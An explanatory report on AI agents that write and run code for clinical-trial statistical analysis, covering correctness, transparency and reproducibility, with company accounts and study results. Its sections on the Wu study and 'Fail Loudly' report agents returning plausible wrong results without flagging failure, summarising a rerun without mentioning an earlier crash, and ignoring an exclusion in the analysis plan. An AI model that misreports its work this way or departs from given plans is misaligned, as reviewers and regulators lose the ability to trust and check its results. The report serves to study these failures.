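# AI agents for data analysis in regulated pharmaceutical work: correctness, transparency and reproducibility

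## How clinical trial data are analysed, and what an AI agent does

A clinical trial tests a medicine in people. The company that runs the trial, its sponsor, sends the results to a regulator, which judges whether the medicine should go on sale. The regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the European Medicines Agency in the European Union. The regulator's reviewers work from datasets, tables and reports instead of seeing the patients, so they need to be able to check how the sponsor arrived at each number.

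Until recently, people wrote the programs that produced those numbers. In 2025 and 2026, drug companies began to give some of this work to AI agents, which can plan a statistical analysis, write and run the code, and report the result. This may save a good deal of time, but it also reopens the question of what a reviewer needs in order to trust a result, which the industry had largely settled for human programmers. The usual answer is that the analysis should be correct, transparent and reproducible. The easiest way to see what this involves is to follow a single number.

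### One percentage, from the clinic to the regulator

Suppose that a table in a trial's final report shows headache in 12 of the 240 patients who took a new drug, or 5.0%. (These are made-up figures, but the route is the standard one.)

The number starts when a patient tells a nurse about a "pounding head since Tuesday". The clinic's staff enter the phrase, the start date and the severity in an electronic form. A medical coder later matches the phrase to a standard dictionary term, Headache, so that different descriptions of the same symptom are grouped together.

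Programmers then move the collected data into SDTM (the Study Data Tabulation Model), a format from the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium, or CDISC. SDTM puts demographics, laboratory results and adverse events in separate datasets. The adverse-event dataset has one row for each event, so it might hold 18 headache rows from 14 patients on the drug if a few of them had more than one headache.

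The programmers then derive further datasets from SDTM in a second format, ADaM (the Analysis Data Model), which structures the data for analysis. Some ADaM variables are copied directly from SDTM, while others require complicated derivations (Yan, 2026, *ClinAgent*). The headache count needs two derived flags. The first marks patients who took at least one dose and so belong to the trial's safety population. Of the 250 patients assigned to the drug, 10 never took it, which leaves 240. The second marks events that began after the first dose. Two of the 14 patients had headaches only before treatment, so removing their three rows leaves 15 rows from 12 patients.

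A final program counts the patients, divides 12 by 240 and prints "12 (5.0%)". These tables, along with graphs and row-by-row listings of the data, are the trial's tables, figures and listings (TFLs).

Small changes in the program can change the cell. If the program counts headaches instead of patients, the cell becomes 15 (6.3%). If it includes headaches from before treatment, the cell becomes 14 (5.8%), and if it divides by all 250 assigned patients, the rate drops to 4.8%. Any of these values would look normal in the table.

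For this reason the trial's statistician writes a statistical analysis plan (SAP) before anyone knows the results. The SAP defines who belongs to the safety population, which events count and which analyses the report will contain. Statistical programmers, who are usually different people from the statistician, turn it into detailed specifications and then into programs, mostly in SAS and increasingly in R. Yan estimates that a typical Phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually comes before approval, needs 8 to 15 ADaM datasets, 100 to 500 TFLs and 12 to 24 person-months of programming, with a further 30 to 50% for quality control. Yan also cites a finding that 76% of trial protocols are amended at least once, and an amendment can require programmers to redo finished work.

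In double programming, the classic form of quality control, two people write the same analysis separately from one specification and then compare results. If one program gives 12 and the other 15, either somebody has misread the specification or the specification is unclear, and the two programmers have to find out which. Comparing results does not reveal a mistake that both programmers have made.

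Errors do get past independent programming and manual review. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, by Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), statisticians at Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, describes both checks as essential. But it also cites published corrections of wrong arithmetic and wrong denominators in briefing documents for the FDA's cancer-drug advisory meetings.

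The finished table goes into the clinical study report, the sponsor's full account of the trial. The FDA receives that report along with the SDTM and ADaM datasets, a file that defines every variable in them, and programs for the ADaM datasets and the main efficacy analyses. An FDA statistician who doubts the 5.0% can therefore trace the cell back to the ADaM rows and then to SDTM, and recount the 12 patients. This must still be possible when an agent does part of the work.

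### What happens in a session with an agent

A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict text and can write code and prose on request. On its own it only returns text, so a person has to run any code it writes. An AI agent is an LLM that works in a loop of planning, running code or other tools, reading the results and deciding the next step. *Next-Gen Statistical Programming*, by Rothe, Kalappurakal and Liu of Johnson & Johnson (2026), makes a similar distinction between ordinary generative AI, which gives one response to one prompt, and an agent, which is given a goal, chooses its own tools, retries when something fails and consults a human at set points.

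For the headache table, a programmer might ask an agent for the number of treated patients with a headache that began after the first dose. The agent opens the data dictionary, which lists the datasets and their variables, and finds the adverse-event data. It writes a short R program and runs it. R stops with an error because the program uses `TRTEMFL`, the usual name for the flag that marks events after the first dose, and this study used a different name. The agent reads the error message, finds the right name in the variable list, corrects the program and runs it again. The program now returns a number, which the agent reports in a sentence or two.

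Is it the right number? That may depend on the last line of the program:

```r
summarise(n = n())                    # counts rows: 15
summarise(n = n_distinct(USUBJID))    # counts patients: 12
```

`USUBJID` is the standard identifier for a patient. R runs either line without an error. Running and revising code is a good way to fix mistakes that produce error messages, but counting headaches instead of patients produces none, so it helps to give the agent something else to check its work against. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* describes an agent that answers consumers' health questions rather than analysing trials. It writes an analysis plan first, then Python code, which it revises to match the plan and the original question as well as to fix errors. In a trial, the SAP could serve the same purpose if the agent has it and reads it correctly.

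### Code that a model writes, and results that depend on a model

In the session above, the model wrote a program and R did the counting. This is writing-time use, in which the agent writes code that people then check and freeze, and the model plays no part in producing the final result. A programmer could run the frozen headache program five years later without the agent, and R would do the same counting.

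In run-time use, the model itself processes data or makes a judgement each time someone produces the result. Suppose the sponsor replaces the medical coder with an LLM that sorts the free-text descriptions, so that "pounding head since Tuesday" goes under Headache. The model's judgements are then part of the data. If the supplier updates the model and the new version reclassifies one patient's "pressure behind the eyes" from Headache to an eye disorder, the headache count in the table falls from 12 (5.0%) to 11 (4.6%), even though nobody has changed any code.

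*Keeping LLMs in Their Lane* (Cheng, 2025) gives a small demonstration of the difference. Joe Cheng, the chief technology officer of Posit, which makes widely used software for R, passed lists of random numbers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked how long each list was. The model answered correctly for lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers, but it answered 1,000 for a list of 10,000 and 100 for a list of 103. This was a quick test of one model that is now well out of date, so the error rate means little today. However, an answer produced this way still comes with no calculation that anyone could check. Cheng prefers to have the LLM write a database query and the database compute the answer, so that the user can see every query and run it again.

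Some systems mix the two. Lu and colleagues built a checker for finished TFLs in which fixed code does all the arithmetic. For a cell such as "12 (5.0%)", it recomputes the percentage from the count and the denominator and compares the result with the printed figure. To do this across hundreds of tables, the checker has to recognise which rows report the same thing. Sponsors word their row labels in many ways, so an LLM interprets the labels every time the check runs. On simulated cancer-trial reports with reworded labels, the checker found 99% of the planted errors with the LLM and 53% when it relied on exact wording. The checker had rules for every type of planted error, so real reports would probably be harder.

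That is a fairly mild case of run-time use. If the LLM misreads a label, the checker may miss an error or raise a false alarm, but the numbers in the table don't change. When an LLM codes adverse events, however, misreading a description makes the 5.0% itself wrong.

### Correct, transparent, reproducible

Cheng judges each way of using an LLM by whether the analysis is correct, transparent and reproducible, because people who receive an analysis can seldom verify it by direct observation. An analysis is correct if it gives the right answer to the question it was meant to answer. It is transparent if another person can inspect how each number was produced. It is reproducible if running the same code on the same data in the same software environment gives the same result.

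People tend to mention the three together, as though one brought the others with it. None of them does, as the headache table shows:

- Someone pastes the adverse-event listing into a chatbot and asks how many patients had a headache after their first dose. It replies "12 of 240, 5.0%". The answer is correct. There is no method to inspect, though, and the same question tomorrow may get a different reply.
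- A programmer publishes a short, clearly commented script that reads from the live trial database. Anyone can follow it, and a careful reader will notice that it counts headaches instead of patients. It gives 15 on Monday and 16 on Thursday, after a clinic has entered another record, and the programmer kept no copy of Monday's data. The script is transparent and nothing more.
- A vendor's sealed program takes the frozen datasets and returns 15 (6.3%) every time, on every computer. The result is perfectly reproducible. It is also wrong, and since no one outside the vendor can read the code, the sponsor can't find out why.

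Using an agent at writing time makes transparency and reproducibility much easier, because it leaves an ordinary program that people can read, store and rerun. It helps far less with correctness, since an unchanged program with the wrong last line will give 15 every time it is run.

### What drug companies have reported

Most first-hand knowledge of agents in statistical programming comes from conference papers by the companies' own programmers. The fullest account comes from Rothe and colleagues at Johnson & Johnson, who present it as their own view and not the company's.

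Their system drafts R code for tables, listings and graphs. It runs on an Amazon coding agent that uses Anthropic's Claude models. The agent starts from an empty mock-up of the table with programming notes, looks up which ADaM variables the study has, writes a plan and then writes the code section by section. In the current version, it stops at six points to wait for the programmer's approval. The AI's part ends with the sixth approval, which comes after the programmer has run the draft. The company then validates the code in the same way as any other code, so this is clearly writing-time use.

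Nine experienced programmers tested an earlier version, which had only two such stops, by using it to recreate outputs from nine completed studies where validated results already existed for comparison. In 55 of their 329 attempts, about one in six, the code produced nothing that they could evaluate. Accuracy improved when programmers went back for further rounds. Results were best for listings and worst for tables, which the authors attributed to the complexity of tables. They planned to have the system in the company's regulatory reporting environment by the start of the third quarter of 2026.

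Rothe and colleagues also report time savings of 73% for graphs, 59% for tables and 46% for listings. These numbers deserve some caution because the programmers only estimated how long each output would have taken them by hand, which Rothe and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

The measured time ended when the programmer received the generated code, before anyone had run it or checked its output. The estimate for manual work covered the whole job of producing a finished table, so the true saving is likely to be smaller than this comparison suggests.

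Programmers at other large companies have described narrower tools. *Using AI to Convert ADaM Specifications to R Code* (Ehmann and Offenbecker, 2026) describes a process at GSK that generates R programs from written specifications and ends with human review. It was developed partly because companies are moving from SAS to R, which many programmers find hard to learn. *Enhancing ADaM Specification Validation and Generation of SAS Codes Using LLM* (Tatikonda, Nakaya and Kongara, 2026) describes work at Takeda in which a model checks the specifications and writes SAS code. *A Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Framework for ADaM Standardization* (Xia and Du, 2026) presents a way to rework another company's ADaM code to Merck & Co.'s standards after Merck acquires that company's studies. Some of these tools may be closer to a single request to an LLM than to a full agent.

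Interest is wide. PharmaSUG's *Conference Proceedings* (2026), from a meeting of statistical programmers in Boston, list 27 papers in the AI track, with authors from Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and BeOne Medicines among others. A paper from Kardigan Bio is about using Claude to write the independent program in quality control, which is the second programmer's job in double programming. The programme also includes a talk on manual ADaM checks "that AI Can't Do". Conference titles are weak evidence of what companies run in production.

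According to *AGENTS.md, {admiral}, and the AI-Assisted Programmer*, the open-source R package admiral, which programmers use to build ADaM datasets, now comes with over 1,300 lines of instructions for AI agents. One instruction tells the agent to begin each new R file with a set comment confirming that it has loaded the guidelines, though an agent could write the comment without loading them.

The FDA introduced its own agents in December 2025 and uses them for exploratory work. *Agentic AI in US Regulatory Science* (American Statistical Association, 2026), the programme for a September 2026 workshop session, lists an FDA speaker on trial agents that might process CDISC submissions and generate code to verify results. It also lists a Takeda statistician on the agents that drug companies already use, with reference to a comparison of 14 large companies, but it reports no findings.

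There are fewer figures on quality than descriptions of tools. Yan compared LLM-written ADaM specifications with the experts' version for one cardiovascular study, and 72.1% of the derivations were correct. The share was above 96% in simple datasets and below 55% in complex ones. *Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research* (Grambow, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of biostatisticians at Duke and Stanford in the autumn of 2024, before agents were common. Of the 69 respondents, 44 used LLMs, and 29 of the 41 who answered a question about errors had encountered errors that could have had significant consequences. In one case the model had swapped exposure and outcome when interpreting an odds ratio. The respondents were academics, and the models they used have since been replaced several times, so the results are better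 treated as historical.

Vendors and consultants claim much larger gains. McKinsey's *Agentic AI* says agents raise programmers' productivity by up to 60% and cut the time to build a trial database from two or three months to less than two weeks. It names no study, company or method behind either figure.

This seems to be common. Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026) looks at claims about AI across clinical trials, including recruitment and monitoring, and concludes: "Capability claims verify. Magnitude claims do not." It reports that many of the percentages in circulation go back to a single review article that cites no primary study for them. Saram sells AI tools, so it is not a neutral source, but its complaint fits the McKinsey figures well. The Johnson & Johnson savings have problems too, but unlike with the McKinsey figures, a reader can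 find out who made the estimates, which outputs they cover, and the point at which timing stopped.

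## What makes an analysis correct

An analysis can be wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of error often misses the others. It helps to ask separately whether the code runs, whether it computes what its author intended, whether it follows the statistical analysis plan (SAP), whether the SAP suits the question and the data, and whether the text reports the output accurately.

### One table, five ways to fail

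The easiest thing to check is whether the code runs. In the headache example, it did not run because of the misnamed flag. Noticing such a fault takes no knowledge of statistics, and an agent can usually fix it from the error message.

Code that runs may still not compute what its author meant. For example, an agent may write the comment "count patients with a headache" above a line that counts rows rather than patients. A reviewer can ask a human programmer what the line was for, but with an agent, the closest thing to an intention is the plan or comment it wrote before the code.

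A program can also do exactly what its author intended and still depart from the SAP. For example, a programmer might decide to divide by the number of patients assigned to the drug, and the program might do so correctly. The choice is understandable because trials often analyse a drug's benefits in all assigned patients, but this SAP specifies treated patients only. Someone has to compare the program with the SAP to find the problem.

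The SAP itself can also be wrong. Suppose patients on the drug stayed in the trial for twelve months on average, while patients on placebo stayed for six because many dropped out. The SAP specifies the share of patients in each group with at least one headache, and the program correctly prints 12 of 240 (5.0%) for the drug and 6 of 240 (2.5%) for placebo. The drug seems to double the risk, but patients on it had twice as long to get a headache, and the headache rate per month of treatment was about the same in both groups. The statistician should have chosen a rate per month. Statisticians try to prevent this mistake by agreeing early on the estimand, a precise statement of the quantity the analysis should estimate. Software can't easily check that choice, because it depends on knowing the disease, the drug and what happened to the patients.

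Finally, the study report can misstate a correct table. For example, it may say "there were 12 headaches on the drug" when the table shows 15 headaches in 12 patients. Agents now write report text as well as code, so somebody has to check the text against the output. *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* reports that its author used Claude Code to help write and debug the R programs, and checked every published figure against their output.

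Of these five faults, only the misnamed flag produced an error message. Counting rows instead of patients and using the wrong denominator are silent errors, meaning mistakes in code that runs without warning and gives a plausible but wrong result. An unsuitable SAP also gives no warning, though it isn't a coding mistake.

Silent errors seem to account for a large share of agent failures. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 580 runs in which one agent had scored zero on general data-analysis tests. In 405 of them, the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure, even though it had a built-in step for checking its own work. Because all 580 runs were failures, these figures don't give the agent's overall error rate. In one example, the task was to set two top-five rankings side by side, but the program paired every row of one ranking with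 every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows.

### Twenty-seven runs on eye-clinic data

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, examined where such errors arise in clinical data. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of patient records that already had a published analysis. The records come from routine care, not a trial, but trials, especially in cancer, use the same statistical methods.

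The data cover 118,255 clinic visits for 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Patients receive repeated eye injections to slow the disease. In *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years of Anti-Vascular Endothelial Growth Factor*, Fu, Keenan and colleagues (2020) studied how long an eye took to reach 70 letters on a standard reading chart, how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters or fewer. They released their data and R script, so Wu and colleagues could compare the agent's numbers with those from the script.

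The agent worked in one of three modes. In Chat it could not run scripts by itself. In Code it wrote files and ran R or Python on the user's computer, and in Cowork, the most autonomous mode, it could also choose the programming language and the approach. It had one of three tasks:

- propose two research questions from the data alone;
- write an SAP from the three outcome definitions, then carry it out;
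- carry out an SAP that the researchers had drafted from the methods section of the original paper.

Wu and colleagues ran each combination three times in fresh sessions, for a total of 27 runs, 18 of which included an analysis. They never gave the agent the original paper or script.

Judging those analyses takes three statistical ideas. The first is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which accounts for eyes whose records end before they reach 70 letters. Some patients die, move away or are still under treatment when the data end, and a plain average of the times to 70 letters would leave their eyes out. A Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each eye for as long as the clinic followed it. Suppose ten eyes start treatment and two reach 70 letters in the first year, so that 80% have not. Three patients then leave the clinic, leaving five eyes under observation. If one of those five reaches 70 letters in the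 second year, the other four-fifths have not, and the estimated share of eyes still below 70 letters is 80% × 4/5 = 64%. The usual summary is the median, which Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha (2020), in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)*, describe as the time by which the event has occurred in half of the participants.

A hazard ratio compares speeds. The hazard is the rate at which eyes that have not yet reached 70 letters are reaching it at a given moment. The Cox model, the standard tool here, assumes that each variable multiplies this rate by a constant factor:

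hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(b₁), the hazard ratio. Fu and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.43 for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start. Eyes that started five letters better therefore reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate, other things being equal.

Concordance is the share of pairs of eyes that the model ranks correctly. The model ranks a pair correctly if it predicted the higher hazard for the eye that reached 70 letters first. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

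Wu and colleagues report the following results for the first outcome, time to 70 letters. "Own plan" means that the agent wrote the SAP, and "given plan" means that the researchers wrote it.

| Run | Eyes | Hazard ratio for starting vision | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference script | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Own plan, Chat 1 | 5,794 | crashed | 0.700 (rerun) |
| Own plan, Chat 2 and 3, Code 1 to 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
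| Own plan, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 | not given |
| Own plan, Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Own plan, Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 | not given |
| Given plan, Chat 1 | 5,978 | 1.260 | not given |
| Given plan, Chat 2 | 5,978 | 1.219 | not given |
| Given plan, Chat 3 and Code 3 | 5,978 | about 1.430 | not given |
| Given plan, Code 1 | 5,978 | 1.264 | not given |
| Given plan, Code 2 | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
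| Given plan, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.433 | not given |
| Given plan, Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |
| Given plan, Cowork 3 | no output | no output | no output |

### The missing 184 eyes

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The article's table shows the same error in one Cowork run, although the text mentions only the six. The cause was a strict inequality (`>` or `<`), which drops values that fall exactly on the limit, whereas `>=` or `<=` keeps them. In the headache table, the same mistake would drop headaches that began on a cut-off date the statistician meant to include.

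The lost eyes are about 3% of the total, and their absence barely affects the results. The median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without them. A reader could detect the error only from the number of eyes, and only if they knew the correct number. Repeating the analysis didn't reveal the error, because all three repeats in each mode made the same mistake.

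Wu and colleagues think that the agent defaults to a strict inequality when nobody has specified the boundary. With the researchers' SAP, which did specify it, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes. If a plan doesn't specify the boundary, a program can use either a strict or a non-strict inequality and still follow it, so the mistake is at least partly in the plan. The SAP should state whether a value equal to the limit counts.

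### A hazard ratio in the wrong units

Five of the runs with missing eyes reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 where the reference has 1.434. This looks like a large discrepancy, and the published table flags it with a warning triangle. The footnote to the triangle explains that the agent gave the ratio for one letter instead of five. If one letter multiplies the hazard by 1.075, five letters multiply it by 1.075 five times over:

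1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44

The model is therefore almost the same as the reference. Its concordance is the same, 0.749, because a change of units can't change which of two eyes has the higher predicted hazard.

Wu and colleagues class this as a lack of basic clinical judgment, because eye doctors think in lines of five letters. That seems a bit harsh, since the number is correct, but a reader who took 1.075 for the effect of a whole line would badly underestimate how much starting vision matters. A trial's SAP would probably specify five letters, in which case reporting 1.075 would depart from it.

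### The variable that the plan excluded

The injection-count error is more troubling because the instruction was clear. The researchers' statistical analysis plan excluded the number of injections from the Cox model and explained why, but all eight runs that completed the task included it.

The number of injections grows during follow-up, so the data need a layout in which it can change. Statisticians call this the counting-process layout. It splits each eye's history into intervals, with one row for each, as in this invented example:

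| Eye | From day | To day | Injections so far | Reached 70 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 28 | 1 | no |
| A | 28 | 61 | 2 | no |
| A | 61 | 97 | 3 | yes |

The agent built the layout that the SAP described and also used the injection column in the model. One reason to leave such a column out is that doctors decide on further injections partly by how the eye is doing. The injection count therefore contains some information about the outcome, and including it can distort the estimates for other variables.

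In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision was 12 to 15% lower than the reference, while in the other four it was within half a percent. Someone who checked only the hazard ratio would have passed those last four, including the run the article calls the most accurate, even though all four broke the SAP.

Wu and colleagues suggest that LLMs reproduce what a statistical analysis plan (SAP) describes more reliably than they leave out what it excludes. All eight runs failed to apply an exclusion, but it was the same exclusion each time, from a single SAP. They recommend that the SAP give a reason for each exclusion, but this SAP gave one and the error still occurred in every run. They also recommend comparing the model formula with the SAP line by line, which would have caught the error each time.

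### Too many rows

In one Cowork run with the researchers' statistical analysis plan, the agent switched from R to Python and split the follow-up into 83,088 intervals. The reference has 35,949, or about six per eye. The concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.

Finer intervals alone should not harm a Cox model if every row has the right values, because each eye still counts only once at any moment. But they may affect concordance if a program compares rows as though each were a separate eye, because splitting the rows differently changes which pairs it compares. Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated figure to the over-splitting and to differences between software libraries.

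Whatever its exact cause, the error made the model look better, with a concordance of 0.867, so a reviewer had less reason to look for a fault. Checking the number of rows in the log would have revealed the error.

The same run also got the direction of an effect backwards. Its output for the second outcome indicated that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for less time. The agent's summary called this "paradoxically associated" and did not investigate further. Checking the summary against the output would not have caught the error, because the two matched, but an eye doctor would probably have questioned the result.

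### A crash that the summary left out

In the first Chat run, the agent's SAP treated starting vision as a continuous measurement, in steps of five letters. Its script treated vision as a set of categories, and crashed. The agent corrected the script, reran it and summarised the new results without mentioning the crash or the change.

Rerunning a corrected script is normal, and the figures in the summary may well have been right, but they didn't come from the script the agent first delivered. A reviewer who opened that script to see how the agent had calculated the concordance of 0.700 would find that it can't produce a concordance.

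### Good plans, good prose and what lay between

In all nine statistical analysis plans, the agent chose suitable methods and named the main variables. In each, it also proposed an additional analysis for patients who stop treatment before their vision declines, and another to avoid a well-known bias in the second outcome, which is limited to eyes that have already reached 70 letters. The 18 research questions scored 4.2 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. Some of the more original questions needed information that the dataset didn't contain.

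The Kaplan-Meier medians were almost identical across the 17 completed runs. The agent's plain summaries of results also matched the logs in nearly every run, so it was good at copying numbers from output into text.

Better statistical analysis plans (SAPs) did not lead to better code. The two SAPs that Wu and colleagues rated highest came from the run that crashed and from a Cowork run whose program included the injection count even though its SAP had excluded it. The vaguest of the nine SAPs led to the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427, close to the reference. Wu and colleagues present this only as a pattern in a small sample, and nine plans are too few to establish that plan quality and code quality are unrelated. Their explanation, that an LLM writes prose and code by separate processes, is speculative, and they also suggest that limits on how much text the model can take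 into account may be responsible. Even so, a sponsor clearly cannot verify an agent's program by approving the agent's SAP.

The agent also wrote a longer narrative for each completed analysis, in the style of a journal article. A clinician compared each narrative with the original paper and judged its interpretation, its clinical implications and its agreement with the paper's main findings. Eight of the 17 narratives were satisfactory on all three, seven had minor issues, and two contained errors that could mislead a doctor. One of these two contained the reversed effect. In the other, the agent claimed that one of the two drugs, aflibercept, was better at bringing eyes to 70 letters, but the original study had found no difference.

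Comparing the narrative ratings with the table of results shows that a satisfactory narrative was very weak evidence of correct code. Of the eight satisfactory narratives, three came from runs that had lost 184 eyes, and four from runs that had included the injection count in the model against instructions. Only one came from a run with neither fault. The clinician wasn't careless, since the errors had hardly changed the conclusions in those runs.

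### How good was the reference answer?

So far, "wrong" has mostly meant "different from the published script". That script has problems of its own.

Wu and colleagues afterwards tested the Cox model's central assumption, that each variable's hazard ratio stays constant throughout follow-up, and found that several important variables, including starting vision, violated it. If starting vision matters a great deal in the first year and much less in the fifth, a single hazard ratio of 1.43 is a kind of average that may not describe either year well. The agent did not test the assumption in any of its 18 analysis runs and mentioned it in only one. When the researchers later told it to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

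Scoring against a reference can therefore penalize a better analysis. An agent that had noticed the problem and fitted a better model would have reported different hazard ratios, which the comparison would have counted as errors, while agents that repeated the flaw matched the reference. Agreement with a reference can show that a program does what the reference program does, but not that either program suits the data.

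The researchers also criticise the script for ignoring clustering by patient. A person's two eyes tend to resemble each other, so treating them as unrelated overstates the evidence. *Levels of complement factor H-related 4 protein do not influence susceptibility*, another study of macular degeneration, uses both common remedies, which are to analyse one eye per patient or to add a term to the model that links a patient's two eyes. However, Fu and colleagues describe 7,802 first-treated eyes in 7,802 patients. If that means one eye each, there are no pairs to link, and the omission may matter little.

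The status of the injection count is less clear than the scoring implies. The abstract of the original paper lists the number of injections among the predictors of reaching 70 letters, with a hazard ratio of 1.12, which can only come from a model that contains the variable. Perhaps the original team fitted a separate model for it. In the newer article, a footnote to the results table describes the injection count as a "required" variable that the agent had failed to handle properly as time-varying, yet the same column marks the reference itself as incorrect. The eight runs still departed from the SAP they were given, but the study doesn't settle whether the SAP was right to exclude the variable.

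The Kaplan-Meier medians look reassuring but still need checking. For the first and third outcomes, the agent's medians of about 2.0 and 8.7 years match the original paper by Fu and colleagues. For the second, the time that an eye stays at 70 letters or better, the runs agreed on 0.54 years, but the paper reports 1.1. Either the released script doesn't produce the published figure, or all the runs measured something else. Wu and colleagues call Kaplan-Meier estimation possibly dependable because the runs were so consistent, but the runs could be this consistent under either explanation.

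The public data also differ from the data used in the original analysis. According to the documentation for *Twelve years neovascular AMD survival data* in eyedata, an R package that includes the dataset, the public version gives age only in bands such as 70 to 79, to protect patients' identity. The original analysis used exact age. Wu and colleagues faulted one narrative for finding no effect of age on reaching 70 letters, when the original paper had found one. This may be partly because the agent had less precise information about age.

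A live trial has no published result to compare an analysis with. The code can instead be checked against the statistical analysis plan (SAP). If the plan is specific enough, it is a better standard than an old result for judging whether the code does what the statistician specified. People who know the disease and the data still have to judge whether the plan specifies the right analysis.

### How far the results carry

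This was a pilot study of one agent on one dataset that people had already cleaned. Each combination of mode and task had only three repeats, so a difference between, say, Code and Cowork could easily be due to chance. Anthropic has since superseded Sonnet 4.6, and we can infer little about newer models from how often it made these errors.

In separate sessions without any files, the model could also give the published study's results, including the 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with help from a web search. It could not reproduce the structure of the dataset or the code. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent computed its answers, since it reported 5,794 eyes when it could have given the published figure. Information from the paper may still have helped it choose the methods in its SAPs.

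The study also did not compare the agent with human analysts. Three of the five authors, Fu, Wagner and Keane, had worked on the original analysis, and Fu, who had carried it out, confirmed the checks of the agent's code. Their expertise was useful, but nobody gave the same data and the same three outcome definitions to a group of statisticians, some of whom might also have dropped the 184 eyes.

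## How reliable current agents are at statistical work

Current models carry out a standard statistical test almost perfectly when told which test and variables to use. They do much worse when they have to choose the method themselves, and even the best models sometimes fail questions they usually answer correctly. In a trial package with hundreds of tables, even a small failure rate can leave several tables wrong.

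### When the prompt names the test

*SPSS 31.0 Versus GPT-5.5* (Strale, German and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with SPSS, a long-established statistics package, on thirteen standard procedures from medical statistics, including risk ratios, rank tests, logistic regression, Kaplan-Meier estimates and a Cox model. Every prompt named the data file, the test and the variables, as in "Please run a Kruskal-Wallis Test from the variables Group and Q1_1".

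Most of the results agreed to the last printed digit. For smoking and lung cancer, both gave an odds ratio of 7.3 (95% confidence interval 2.259 to 23.59). Both logistic regressions also matched. This is a clear advance on ChatGPT-4, which struggled with Cox models in earlier research. In a companion comparison, however, the same group found larger differences between GPT-5.5 and SPSS in analyses of variance with several factors or repeated measurements.

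The few disagreements in the newer comparison are worth a closer look:

| Result | SPSS 31 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test, z | −2.956 | −3.01 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p-value | 0.003 | 0.0031 |
| Cox model, hazard ratio for treatment | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 0.048 to 0.656 | 0.041 to 0.574 |
| Its p-value | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Strale and colleagues attribute the Wilcoxon difference to how each program corrects for tied values. But GPT-5.5's z and p-value can't both come from the usual calculation, in which the p-value follows directly from z. Its z of −3.01 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0026, while the p-value it reported, 0.0031, matches the z that SPSS printed.

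The hazard ratio is 13% lower than the one from SPSS. This may not be an error, because statistical programs have different rules for patients who reach the outcome at the same recorded time, and in a sample of 40 the choice of rule can change the estimate noticeably. The article does not establish that this caused the difference. It treats the gap as minor because both p-values are below 0.05, which is reasonable if the only question is whether the treatment worked. But in a submission, the hazard ratio itself goes into the study report, and an FDA statistician who reran the analysis and got 0.177 instead of 0.154 would want an explanation.

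The comparison leaves out most of a statistician's work, because people had already cleaned the data and chosen the tests. The researchers repeated some of the SPSS analyses to confirm that the output was stable, but they report no repeats for GPT-5.5, whose stability was much less certain.

### When the agent has to find the method

In *DARE*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the harder skill with RStatBench, a set of 100 tasks in R. They ran example scripts from R package documentation to get reference answers, then turned each script's purpose into a request that names neither the package nor the function. An agent had up to 20 steps to inspect the data, write R code and report the result. Ten models attempted every task once.

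The agents answered 31.8% of the tasks correctly on average. The researchers then added a search tool that picked three R functions likely to suit the request and gave the agent their documentation. Every model improved, and the average rose to 62.2%. The best model, Grok 4.5, reached 72%.

In one genomics task, the agent was asked for a "regulatory score", which a specialised R function estimates from sequencing counts. With the documentation, the agent used that function and got the reference answer, −0.2185. Without it, the agent's program also ran without trouble, but it took the logarithm of a ratio of two counts and reported the result, −0.348, as the estimated score.

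Sun and colleagues' breakdown of the failures can be regrouped by whether a user would notice them:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 318 | 622 |
| No answer, or the requested result missing | 192 | 48 |
| Wrong answer | 490 | 330 |

The documentation removed three-quarters of the visible failures but only a third of the wrong answers. Even with it, about 35% of the answers that agents delivered were wrong. It also turned 29 correct runs into incorrect ones. The number of runs with a wrong count, data shape or selection of items was the same in each condition, at 113. This is discouraging for clinical tables, which consist largely of counts of selected patients.

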